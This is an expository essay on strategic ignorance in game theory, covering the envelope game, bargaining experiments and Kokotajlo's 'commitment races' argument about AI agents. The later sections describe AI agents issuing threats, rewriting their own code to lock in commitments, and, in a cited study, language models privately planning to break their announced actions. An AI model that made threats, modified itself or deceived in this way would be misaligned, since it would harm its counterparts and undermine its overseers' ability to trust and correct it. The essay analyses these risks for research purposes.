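People sometimes avoid or suppress information to influence themselves. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues point out in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that standard economic models can't meaningfully produce this behavior, because someone who can look at information privately, at no cost, and process it perfectly has no reason to avoid it. To explain it, a model has to drop one of the standard assumptions, such as that a person's preferences stay the same.

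Suppose that on Friday someone will be offered a treat that gives her 6 in pleasure but later causes her harm of either 8 or 20, with equal probability. On Monday she counts the harm in full and hopes to refuse, but on Friday she will count only half of it. If she doesn't know which harm to expect, she will weigh an expected 7 against 6 and refuse, for a payoff of 0. If she learns that the harm is 8, she will count it as 4 and accept, for a payoff of -2 when the harm is counted in full. If she learns that it is 20, she will count it as 10 and refuse. Finding out therefore lowers her expected payoff by 1, so on Monday she would rather not know.

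If she has already found out how large the harm is, she could destroy her notes. She would have to do so whatever they contained, because if she destroyed them only when the harm was 8, she would infer from their absence on Friday that it was 8.

The woman doesn't need to convince anyone else that she has forgotten. Her Friday self acts on what it actually knows, so she can forget in secret, and a hidden copy of her notes would matter only if she found it again. Against a rival, forgetting helps by changing what the rival believes, so the pharmacy does best by pretending to forget. The pharmacy gains by forgetting even though it wants the same thing on both days, because the customer reacts to its memory. The woman would gain nothing by destroying her notes if she counted the harm in full on Friday as well.

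## Simulations and experiments with people who choose not to look

People who ask for help can be wary of a helper who first finds out how much work is involved. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) compare a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper with one who first asks how many pages it has. The second may also agree, but her question suggests she would have refused a longer paper. Hoffman and colleagues built a model called the envelope game to work out when people benefit from helping without asking.

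### One envelope, opened or not

*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) presents the simplest version, which has four stages. First, a random draw determines whether player 1 would give up a little or a lot by cooperating, and the result is sealed in an envelope. Player 1 then chooses whether to open it. Player 2 sees whether she opened it, but not what it contains, and decides whether to deal with her. If he refuses, both get 0. If he accepts, she either cooperates or defects.

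Suppose that if player 1 cooperates, she gets 4 minus a cost of either 1 or 4, and player 2 gets 2. If she defects, she gets 1 and player 2 gets -4. Let p be the chance that the cost is high.

If player 1 looks, she cooperates when the cost is low, because she gets 3 rather than 1, and defects when it is high, because she gets 1 rather than 0. Player 2 gains 2 when she cooperates and loses 4 when she defects. If p is the probability that the cost is high, his expected payoff from dealing with her is 2(1 - p) - 4p, or 2 - 6p. This is negative when p exceeds 1/3, so he then does better to turn her away.

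A player 1 who has not looked must do the same thing whatever the envelope holds. Cooperating costs her 1 + 3p on average and leaves her with 3 - 3p, which beats the 1 she would get by defecting as long as p is below 2/3. Player 2 can work this out, so he accepts her. Between the two bounds, then, not looking is an equilibrium. In symbols, with b and d for the payoffs from cooperation (before costs) and defection, subscripts 1 and 2 for the players, and c for the low and high costs, the condition is

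$$\frac{b_2}{b_2-d_2} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{b_1-d_1-c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}}-c_{\text{low}}}.$$

The left side is the point at which player 2 stops tolerating a partner who looks, so it depends only on his payoffs. The right side depends only on player 1's payoffs, because it is where she would lose too much by helping blindly.

The next table gives the payoffs for three values of p, with player 1's first.

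| Chance of a high cost | If player 2 accepts someone who has not looked | If player 2 accepts someone who has looked | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1, 2 | 2.4, 0.2 | Player 1 looks, and player 2 accepts her |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 2 | 2, -1 | Player 1 does not look, and player 2 accepts her |
| 0.8 | 1, -4 | 1.4, -2.8 | Player 2 refuses to deal with her either way |

Player 2 does better when p is 0.5 than when it is 0.3, even though player 1 gives up more by cooperating. At 0.3, player 2 still gains slightly from accepting a partner who looks, so he can't credibly threaten to reject her, and she looks. At 0.5, he would lose by accepting a partner who looks. Player 1 knows this, so she leaves the envelope shut and cooperates every time. At 0.8, player 1 would defect even without looking, so leaving the envelope shut no longer reassures him.

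When p is 0.5, player 1 gets 0 if she opens the envelope in front of player 2 and 1.5 if she leaves it shut. If she could open it without his noticing, she would get 2. If he notices a peek with probability r, peeking earns her 2(1 - r) on average, which is less than 1.5 when r is above 1/4. So he doesn't have to watch her perfectly, but he does have to keep watching until she acts. If she could open the envelope after he had accepted her, she would, and he would have no reason to accept her.

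Talking does little to change this. A promise to cooperate at any cost isn't believable when keeping it at the high cost would give her 0 and breaking it would give her 1. Nor can she convince him by saying that she hasn't looked, since a player who had looked would say the same. If she could show him the contents, she could open the envelope, produce it when the cost was low, and accept rejection when it was high. With these payoffs that earns her 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, the same as not looking. If the high cost were 4.5 instead of 4, not looking would earn her only 1.25, and she would rather look and show. Player 2 would then be worse off, because he would get 2 only half the time. Ignorance therefore suits player 1 best when she can't prove what she has learned, or when cooperating at the high cost still leaves her better off than having no partner.

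Leaving the envelope shut may also show what kind of person player 1 is. Some people might cooperate whatever the envelope contains, out of loyalty or habit. They have no use for a peek, while an ordinary player 1 gains 0.5 from one that nobody notices. If peeks often go unnoticed, the people player 2 catches looking will mostly be those who might defect, so he can learn something from a shut envelope even if it doesn't commit anyone to cooperating. A loyal player leaves it shut only so that player 2 will recognise her as loyal, whereas a self-blinder does so to control her own later choice.

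### How a population might learn not to look

People who help without asking what they would have to give up may just feel that it would be wrong to ask. Most of them have not worked out an equilibrium, so Hoffman and colleagues used a version of the game with many rounds to study whether the habit could spread through learning or evolution.

In each round of this version, player 1 receives an envelope that contains the size of her temptation to defect. She chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to continue. If he does, there is a fixed chance of another round.

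Suppose that cooperation gives a payoff of 1 per round to each player and that the chance of another round is 80%. An unbroken relationship then lasts five rounds on average and is worth 5 to each of them. If player 1 defects, she gets 3 in seven rounds out of ten and 9 in the other three, while player 2 loses 4. If she cooperates only when the temptation is low, player 2 gets an average of -0.5 per round, so he is better off without her.

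If player 2 will leave as soon as player 1 looks, player 1 has to decide whether to defect without knowing the temptation. Defecting would bring her 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9, or 4.8, on average and end a relationship worth 5, so she cooperates. If he doesn't mind her looking, she will eventually open an envelope that contains a 9, and take it. Not looking protects the relationship because she has to resist only the average temptation instead of the largest one.

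Hoffman and colleagues explain why player 2 would leave a partner who looked and then cooperated, even though he hasn't lost anything yet. They argue that being strict gains him nothing if nobody ever looks, but that he does better to take notice if there is even a small chance that player 1 will look. They prove that the equilibrium can be made subgame perfect, which means that neither player would want to abandon the plan at any point, including points they never expected to reach. They also allow for a wider range of strategies than the few they simulate. As long as these don't involve randomising or depend on the round number, the game still has only three equilibria: player 1 cooperates without looking, she looks and cooperates anyway, or she always defects and player 2 always leaves.

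Hoffman and colleagues simulated two populations. Members of the first can cooperate without looking, look and cooperate, look and cooperate only when the temptation is low, or always defect. Members of the second can leave when the partner looks, leave when the partner defects, or always leave. A strategy spreads in proportion to its payoff, which can represent either reproduction or people copying whoever does well. For each of 50 values of the payoff from cooperation, they started the populations from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies and recorded the mixtures after 1,000 generations.

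The populations settled into one of three patterns, each matching one of the three equilibria and stable under the same conditions. With the numbers above, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when the payoff from cooperation is at least 0.96 per round. When that payoff is at least 1.8, the relationship is worth at least 9, so even a player who looks will cooperate, and player 2 no longer needs to care whether player 1 looks.

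In the pattern where nobody looks, some members of the second population are lax and leave only when a partner defects. The rest are strict and also leave when a partner looks, which deters the first population from looking as long as enough partners are strict. In the example, a player who looks and defects when the temptation is high averages 3.4 against a strict partner and about 7.7 against a lax one. If more than about 37% of partners were lax, she would average more than the 5 she gets by not looking. While nobody looks, strict and lax partners earn the same, so the payoffs don't prevent strict partners from gradually becoming rarer.

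Universal defection is possible at every value of the payoff from cooperation, so the simulations show that a population can learn not to look, but don't establish that this will happen. The model also assumes that Player 2 always sees whether Player 1 looked, which is generous if looking is only a moment's thought. Hoffman and colleagues reply that deliberation is often visible, because people who deliberate take longer to respond, have wider pupils and faster heartbeats, and sometimes blush or stammer.

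### Do people trust those who don't count the cost?

Some older experiments fit the model. In one cited by Hoffman and colleagues, subjects read about people who returned a wallet they had found, and thought better of those who did so without hesitating. Other studies found that people take offence when a close friend immediately repays a kindness, but not when a stranger does. Under the model, immediate repayment suggests that one of the friends has been keeping track of favours. But none of these experiments shows that people avoid information to earn trust. Subjects may have thought less of the hesitant finders simply because they seemed to want the money.

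*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea more directly. In the first experiment, subjects deciding whether to cooperate could choose whether to find out exactly what it would cost them. The second measured how long they spent considering the cost. Both experiments varied whether other people could observe how a subject had reached the decision. This matters because subjects might not check the cost simply to save effort, in which case they would behave the same way whether or not anyone was watching.

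Subjects were more likely to cooperate without calculating the cost when others could observe them. Observers trusted these cooperators more, and the cooperators did prove more trustworthy. That last result is better explained if leaving the envelope shut reveals a person's type than if it acts as a commitment, because not knowing the cost of one decision doesn't prevent anyone from behaving badly in a later one.

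The result from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate in a larger study. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 of 41 online experiments from one journal. They let social scientists bet on which results would replicate, then chose the twelve with the best odds, the twelve with the worst, and two at random. The experiment by Jordan and colleagues was one of the two random choices. The original had 735 observations and the replication had 1,826. Holzmeister and colleagues aimed for samples large enough to give them a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the size of the original, but they found no statistically significant effect in the original direction for this experiment. Their estimate also differed from the original by more than chance would easily explain. Of the 26 experiments,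 14 replicated.

Holzmeister and colleagues retested only one central result from each article, so this failure does not count equally against all of Jordan and colleagues' results. But FORRT, a group that promotes open research, publishes an atlas of replications that lists no other attempt. The experiment was the most direct evidence that people stay ignorant of costs to seem trustworthy, and it's now hard to give it much weight.

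A related finding has also weakened. Hoffman and colleagues hoped to explain why people seem to cooperate more when they decide quickly. In a 2012 experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, people in groups of four contributed more money to a common project when they had to decide fast than when they had to wait. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 attempts to reproduce this result. Among participants who kept to the time limits, those who had to hurry contributed 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original study.

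But leaving out the people who missed the deadline can create such a gap on its own. If slow deciders tend to be less generous, the hurried group loses its least generous members while the other group keeps them. Bouwmeester and colleagues also considered the analysis that includes everyone, and they conclude that the results are consistent with this kind of selection and with time pressure having no effect on cooperation. A quick yes might still help an observer pick out a generous person, which is all player 2 needs, but it's no longer good evidence that people cooperate because they haven't had time to look.

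### Not knowing when the game will end

Hoffman and colleagues also describe a variant in which the envelope hides how likely the players are to meet again. A player who doesn't look can't save her good behaviour for partners who will be able to return it.

A similar problem arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each of two players gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because the other can't retaliate afterward. Since both will defect in the last round anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people often cooperate for a while and then stop near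 the end.

If neither player knows which round will be the last, the argument has no starting point. Let δ be the chance of another round, and suppose each player will cooperate until the other defects, then defect from then on. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 - δ). Defecting now is worth 5, plus 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 - δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is at least 1/2.

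In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues let players choose not to find out how long their game would last. Pairs who didn't know avoided the usual fall in cooperation towards the end, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game, especially when a player did not know that the other had also wanted to remain ignorant. This second result agrees with the theory about public ignorance. A player who turns down the information still risks last-round defection by a partner who may have accepted it, and a partner who can't tell that the player turned it down has the same worry.

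### Refusing to see what a rival has demanded

*Do People Make Strategic Commitments?* (2010), by Anders Poulsen and Michael Roos, reports an experiment in which the option of not looking is closer to driver B's blindfold. Two players divide a sum of money by each naming an amount. If the demands add up to no more than the total, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player names a demand first, and the other can commit beforehand not to see it.

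When two players divide 10, a responder who sees the proposer demand 8 does best to ask for 2. The proposer can foresee this and ask for almost everything. If the responder has publicly refused to look, the proposer can't rely on that concession. Many pairs of demands are then equilibria, including very unequal ones, but 5 each is the obvious choice.

Poulsen and Roos found that their subjects learned to refuse the information only after playing for a long time. People in Schelling's informal sample had readily exploited ignorance that someone else assigned to them, but choosing ignorance seems to be harder. A responder has to imagine how the proposer would behave towards someone who couldn't see, and people learn from most everyday decisions that it's better to look first.

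Poulsen and Roos also found only weak signs that acting earlier made a difference by itself. This suggests that the first player's advantage comes mainly from the second player seeing the demand, which a blindfold can prevent. Blinding oneself would be much less useful if first players often felt entitled to a larger share and second players conceded it even without seeing the demand.

Ignorance can also help the player who makes the offer. In *Strategic Ignorance in Ultimatum Bargaining* (2013), Julian Conrads and Bernd Irlenbusch had a proposer choose between two offers, and a responder could only accept or reject the one chosen. One offer always paid the proposer more, and chance determined whether it was better or worse for the responder than the other offer. The responder always knew which, but the proposer knew in only one of the two treatments.

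When the proposer couldn't know, responders accepted almost every offer, including those that were bad for them, so proposers gained from their own ignorance. This confirms Schelling's idea that ignorance can be a strength in bargaining, but the mechanism differs from the one in the earlier models. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer that paid something, whatever the proposer knew. These responders seem to have cared whether the proposer meant to treat them badly, and they had little reason to blame someone who didn't know. The experimenters decided who would be ignorant in these two treatments. A proposer who chose not to find out might get less sympathy, because the responder could reasonably object to that choice.

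### People who keep looking

In Bagwell's argument, followers dismiss unexpected reports as errors. Huck and Müller's subjects mostly did not, and leaders kept most of their advantage.

In Huck and Müller's game, a naive follower loses little directly. Suppose that reports are wrong 1% of the time and the follower simply believes them. The leader then earns about 4.77 on average from large output and about 3.23 from normal output, so the leader picks large output. The follower gets 2.384, but would get 2.40 by ignoring the reports and always picking small output, if the leader's choice stayed the same. The difference of 0.016 a game is probably too small for anyone to notice. But believing the reports also gives the leader a firm reason to pick large output, and the follower loses much more from that, because the follower would get 4.80 if the leader picked normal output.

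Morgan and Várdy found something similar when followers had to pay to look. In their laboratory study, *An Experimental Study of Commitment in Stackelberg Games with Observation Costs* (2004), leaders kept most of the value of commitment when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. Followers looked less often as the price rose. In the mixed equilibrium, however, the price should not affect how often they look, for the same reason that making simulation easier would not make Alice simulate more often.

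In the two-firm example, the leader prefers large output whenever the follower looks more than half the time. Followers who look at nearly every opportunity therefore make the leader's commitment effective. Each look seems sensible to them because it costs almost nothing and might reveal something. Followers as a group would be better off if leaders knew that no follower would ever look, but a single follower can't bring that about by abstaining, because the leader can't see whether the follower looks.

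These experiments suggest that people rarely choose ignorance at first, even when, in theory, it would benefit them. They choose it more often when they have time to learn and when the other player can see the choice.

### What a laboratory leaves out

In the study by Poulsen and Roos, the experimenters enforced a responder's commitment not to see the proposer's demand, so the proposer had no reason to doubt it. Outside the laboratory, proving that one has not looked is often the hardest part of the strategy. Researchers can therefore use experiments of this kind to test whether people understand the value of public ignorance, but not to measure how often they could obtain it.

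Small payments raise a different problem. In the models, multiplying every payoff by the same number changes nothing, so the envelope game has the same bounds at any stakes. But curiosity, annoyance at an unfair offer and the pleasure of seeming generous don't grow in proportion to the money. A subject may open an envelope out of curiosity if the lost trust costs her only a few pence, but she might not if she could lose a business partner. Responders who forgive an ignorant proposer for a bad offer when little money is at stake might also be less forgiving if the offer affected their livelihood.

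The envelope game is especially hard to test with small payments, because it concerns rare temptations that are large compared with the value of the relationship. An experimenter can offer strangers high and low costs, but both must fit the budget, and the strangers usually have no shared past and expect no future together. People who decline to count favours are protecting friendships or marriages against temptations that may come once in twenty years. Testing whether their ignorance protects these relationships would require following couples or business partners until such a temptation arose.

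## The argument that advanced AI agents would race to commit before looking

Poulsen and Roos had to enforce their subjects' decisions not to look, because people can't easily bind themselves. An AI agent might bind itself by rewriting its own code, and might also predict a rival's choices without meeting it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the post that prompted the dispute about blindfolds, Daniel Kokotajlo explains why such agents might race to commit. He offered the argument in 2019 as strong claims, weakly held. By September 2020 he considered the problem one of the most important things to think about.

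### How the race starts

The argument is about "consequentialists", a word Kokotajlo uses more narrowly than most philosophers do. His consequentialists choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. If a threatener leaves such an agent with a choice between paying 40 and losing 80, it pays, even though the threatener created the choice on purpose. An agent that would refuse out of a sense of justice is not a consequentialist in his sense.

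The argument has five steps.

1. A narrow consequentialist gives in to a credible commitment once it has learned of it, unless giving in would cost it more in reputation than it saves. Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards.
2. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate, so Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies too.
3. When two of them meet, the one whose commitment the other learns of before choosing can dictate terms. In Chicken it throws out the steering wheel, and in dividing a pie it names its own share.
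4. An agent can't give in to a commitment it hasn't learned of, so each agent gains by committing before it learns about the others.
5. AI systems can make commitments that people can't, because they can alter their own code.

Each agent is therefore under pressure to commit early, when it knows least, and two agents that commit without knowing about each other may lock in incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks us to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any threat binding.

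As in Chicken, the AI that commits later can still be the first mover. Suppose one AI binds itself on Monday and another on Wednesday. If the Monday AI predicted the Wednesday AI's commitment and shaped its own to fit, the Wednesday AI was the first mover.

Kokotajlo thinks committing early can benefit an agent even when agents meet repeatedly. According to the folk theorem in game theory, a repeated game can sustain many divisions of the gains, as long as each player expects to be punished for departing from the established one. If both players initially expect player 1 to punish any departure from player 1's favourite division, player 1 will get that division. Player 1 can create that expectation by making a commitment that player 2 learns of early enough.

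A simple example shows how the race can hurt everyone in it. Two AIs have to divide 10. Each can either study the problem thoroughly, which includes learning about the other, or rush to commit to demanding 8. If both study, they get 5 each. If only one rushes, the other finds out and settles for 2. If both rush, then with probability w both commit without knowing the other has, and they fight and get nothing. Otherwise, one of them finds out in time and settles for 2, and each is equally likely to be the one who does. When both rush, each therefore gets 5(1 - w) on average, compared with 5 when both study.

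An AI earns 8 by rushing and 5 by studying if its rival studies. If its rival rushes, it earns 5(1 - w) by rushing and 2 by studying, so rushing is better when w is below 0.6. If w is 0.3, both AIs rush and average 3.5, although each would have earned 5 if both had studied. If w is above 0.6, the decision about when to commit is itself a game of Chicken, since each AI wants to rush only if the other doesn't.

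### Thinking as a way of looking

An agent that is good at prediction can learn of a rival's commitment just by thinking, so covering a camera won't keep it from finding out. It would have to stop reasoning early or decline to simulate the rival. Either is a form of self-blinding if the agent does it to keep the rival's commitment from influencing its own choice.

Kokotajlo considers the pressure strongest in acausal bargaining, where agents that can't exchange messages, perhaps because they are in distant parts of the universe, settle on terms by predicting each other. Because each acts on a prediction of what the other is thinking, bluffing doesn't work, and he sees a constant incentive to commit before thinking further. He also expects agents to want to become updateless early. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its observations, so becoming one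 amounts to making many commitments at once.

Wentworth, who raised the blindfold objection, argued that refusing to simulate is even more effective here. Either side can end the exchange by declining to model the other, so they will bargain only if both expect to gain. Kokotajlo replied that a blindfold works in only one direction. The rival can still simulate the agent that refuses, so the refusal works only if the rival predicts it before committing.

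Refusing also has a price, because an agent that never simulates anyone loses the means by which Alice came to trust Bobble's system.

### Stupid winners

The worry about transparent agents and threats is older than the debate about AI. In 1984 Parfit imagined people who can't deceive each other, and observed that any one of them would gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out his threats, and telling the others. The online discussions of 2009 added computing power to the argument. Kokotajlo originally dated the problem to 2016, but corrected this after Wei Dai, who works on decision theory, found the earlier discussions.

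Dai had suggested in 2009 that the logical order of two agents' decisions depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B can treat A's choice as a reaction to its own, while A has to take B's choice as given. This in effect makes B the first mover. In Chicken, it favours the agent with less computing power, which can throw out its steering wheel knowing that the other will foresee this and swerve.

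The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. Dai gave two reasons why this might not work. If the agent's rivals reason in the same way, they may also decide to use less, and then nobody gains an advantage. And a rival too weak to simulate a powerful agent cannot check whether that agent is really using less. Dai asked why a good decision theory should produce "stupid winners", and Yudkowsky was not convinced that it did.

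Ten years later, Dai thought the first of these reasons might offer a way out of the race. An agent has little reason to think less if it expects its rivals to copy that decision. But he was uneasy about having to use such reasoning to decide how long an AI should think before it commits.

Participants in 2009 also found cases where moving second is better. A commander who knows what the enemy will do has an advantage, as does a rock-paper-scissors player who can predict the opponent. A buyer and a seller, both unsure of the market price, may each prefer the other to name a figure first. Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, so by the theorem of Bassan, Gossner and Zamir nobody should want to be blind in it. Agents have a reason to race only where a commitment can change what a rival wants to do, as it does in Chicken.

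### The agent that can simulate its predictor

An agent with more computing power can also do worse when nobody is making threats. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, an agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, it has left the closed box empty.

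Gary Drescher proposed a variant that became known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor knows only how the agent reasons and how much computing power it has, and doesn't simulate the agent in detail. The agent simulates the predictor completely and learns whether the closed box is full. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can work this out from what it knows about the agent, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

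An agent too weak to run the simulation might still treat the prediction as depending on its choice. It would then take only the closed box, and if the predictor could work that out, the agent would leave with $1,000,000. The stronger agent would gain $999,000 by destroying its simulator, provided it did this before the prediction and the predictor knew about it. The agent's ability to look changes what the predictor does, even though the predictor is not trying to exploit anyone.

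The loss depends on the agent's axioms as well as its computing power. In formal versions of the problem, the agent and the predictor each search for proofs about what the other will do. If the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, the agent can prove that the box is full exactly when the predictor can prove that the agent will take one box. It then takes one box and gets the million. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has only more computing power, the agent can calculate the prediction but can't prove that the reasoning behind it is sound. It then takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Destroying the simulator is a crude remedy, since the agent would do as well if it could simulate the predictor and still take one box.

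### Two AIs with different ideas of fairness

Kokotajlo's main example of a race that ends badly involves two AIs that never set out to exploit anyone. Each thinks for a while about game theory and then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, and their commitments lead to all-out war.

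The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two well-known definitions of a fair bargain, and they can easily disagree. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of energy. A could use all of it, but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two-thirds, so A gets about 67 units and B about 33.

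If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash standard, A demands 67 and B demands 50, for a total of 117. Each AI is asking only for what it sincerely considers fair, and each sees the other as a bully it must punish.

If either AI had learned of the other's standard before binding itself, they could have avoided the war. But suppose B knows that A always looks first and then adapts. B can then lock in the Nash standard and count on A to settle for 50. A can avoid this by binding itself before it looks, and B has the same reason to do so. Kokotajlo claims that the stakes justify much more work on preventing such a war, not that it is the likely outcome.

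### Claiming a share of the pie blindly

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, assumes that both sides will commit without looking and proposes a way to reduce the harm when their commitments conflict. It begins with a civilisation that simulates a hostile AI. The AI threatens to torture the people simulating it unless they serve its goals. If the civilisation had committed beforehand never to give in, and to retaliate with half as much harm as it suffered, the AI would have had nothing to gain from the threat.

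Under this proposal, agents can take their time thinking, as long as they commit before reading anyone else's commitment and before their thinking has used so much computing power that others can no longer simulate them. The two sides then "deliberately blind themselves" to each other's claims, and each commits to a share of a pie.

If both claim 49%, the claims fit together, and backup rules divide what is left over. If both claim 51%, they overlap slightly. Each side has committed to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, and then a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each and cut each other to 49%. Each is now 2 points short, so each destroys another point, which leaves 48%. Being 3 points short raises the extra penalty to 1.5 points, which leaves 47.5%, and the shares keep falling by smaller and smaller amounts. If x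 is the share at which they stop, then

$$x = 49 - 0.5\,(51 - x), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.5x = 23.5 \quad\text{and}\quad x = 47.$$

If both sides claim the same share c, and c is above 50%, the same calculation gives each side 200 - 3c, as long as that is positive. Each side therefore loses 3 points for every point above 50 that both claim.

| Both sides claim | Each keeps | Destroyed in total |
|---|---|---|
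| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

The extra penalty is meant to deter greedy guesses. Without it, each side would destroy only what the other took above its allowance, and a side facing a claim of 51% would keep 49% whether it had claimed 49% or 70%. It might as well claim 70% in the hope of meeting someone who had asked for only 30%. With the extra penalty, if A claims a, B claims b and the claims overlap, A keeps 200 - a - 2b, so a claim of 70% against one of 51% leaves only 28%. Under this rule a small misjudgement loses little and a large one loses a lot, but only if both sides have adopted the rule or something close to it.

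The author lost confidence in the proposal within days. The author first worried that an agent deciding what to claim might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by that side's threats, but still gave the proposal a 75% chance of working. Three days later, the author identified a potentially fatal flaw involving "rocks with ultimatums", the author's term for agents that have made themselves as immovable as a rock.

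An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to a rock only if the rock became one without foreseeing that the agent would yield. The exception spares the agent a damaging fight with such a rock. It also doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become one, since it excludes everyone who was influenced by it. But if agents in general add this exception, anyone who becomes a rock without knowing that this will win does win. Agents would again gain by acting before thinking, and the race may return. The author's remaining claim was that the penalty rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

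A commenter replied that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If most rocks used to be unfair bargainers and are hiding their origins, other agents will learn to suspect all rocks and refuse their ultimatums. The author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but remained unsure that they would.

### Reasons the race might not happen

Some critics think bargaining tricks matter little to a powerful agent. An agent can't use threats to extract a concession that would hurt its rival more than the most harm it could do. An agent much stronger than its rival can do a lot of harm but has little need of the rival's cooperation, and a much weaker one can threaten little. On this view, threats matter only between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than creating them. Kokotajlo accepts that a single AI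 might become so dominant on Earth that bargaining hardly mattered there. He replies that agents able to commit may still have various reasons to do so, and may be under pressure to do it too early. He adds that acausal bargaining could matter even to an AI with no rival on Earth. This second reply will persuade only people who already take acausal bargaining seriously, and Kokotajlo is unsure that acausal trade is real.

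Reputation is a stronger restraint. A schoolchild who gives up lunch money invites more bullying, so even a narrow consequentialist may refuse to give in, and serious threats are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could threaten worse things, could bind themselves more firmly, and might be harder to retaliate against. They might also not believe that many other powerful agents would bully them if they showed weakness. And people do make brutal threats, especially where no government stops them. These are reasons to think reputation might fail, but they don't show that it would, and they are weaker for AI systems that deal with many partners over a long period.

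Altering its code is a weaker way for an AI to commit than it looks, because the AI may be able to alter the code again, and others have to know that it won't. Schlegel and Sun point out that commitments based on code have problems when others can't inspect all of it or when the owner can change it after the inspection. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post described an AI that throws away its steering wheel while relying on an accomplice to fit a new one. An agent loses less by looking at such commitments when they are more doubtful.

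Today's language models don't reliably treat announcements as binding. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models played six repeated games over 10 rounds. The models stated a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then acted. When a model broke its announcement, it had usually planned to in private. Where deception was most common, this was true of over 90% of cases. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk, which produced gaps in their payoffs from the first round. A model that takes announcements at face value is close to Kokotajlo's coward, but a rival can exploit it without committing to anything. However, the models in this study only made verbal announcements and didn't change their code.

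### Would capable agents see the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that the incentive to commit early applies before an agent has become wise enough to notice that a hasty commitment could start a war, and to make a better one. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns, the total to be shared grows while they both wait, and each gains by stopping just before the other does. The AIs would all benefit from learning more before they committed, but each would benefit from committing a little before the rest. He hopes that any AI foolish enough to commit this way would be too foolish to do harm, but he doesn't want to count on it.

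The agent could also make a more flexible commitment, such as promising to retaliate except in certain cases, or to adopt any reasonable bargaining procedure that it and its future partner can agree on. Kokotajlo likes some of these ideas but thinks the problem recurs when the agent decides which exceptions to write. While deciding, the agent may realise that some rival will threaten it no matter what it commits to, and a cowardly agent will then write an exception for that rival.

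Yudkowsky thinks only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into races to commit. Kokotajlo largely agrees that truly rational agents would cope, but he isn't confident that the systems people build will be rational in this sense. A system might learn narrow consequentialism from textbooks, or adopt it because it works well enough when no other agents are around. Dai is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and says he has made little progress on the problem since 2009.

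Kokotajlo has since become more optimistic. He now thinks that an agent which understands the race has a reason to stop being a narrow consequentialist. He also thinks few agents will start out as one, because evolution or learning will usually have given them some defences against exploitation. Bullies also gain less when more potential victims would resist. In the example with 10 to divide, let f be the chance that a rival will hold out for an even split whatever happens. Locking in a demand for 8 yields 8(1 - f) on average, against 5 for agreeing to an even split, so it is the better choice only if f is below 3/8. But an agent that committed before learning this will keep to its demand even against a rival that won't yield.

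### Work from 2026

Recent research has concentrated on making such collisions less destructive. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, sets out a programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, on changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. The two AIs dividing energy could agree to keep their demands of 67 and 50 but look for a less destructive settlement if the demands led to war, without having to agree on what was fair. Sauerberg (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studies a related device, in which the players commit to letting the result of a game with no stakes determine what they do in the real one, and then play it. Finding out whether such an improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings.

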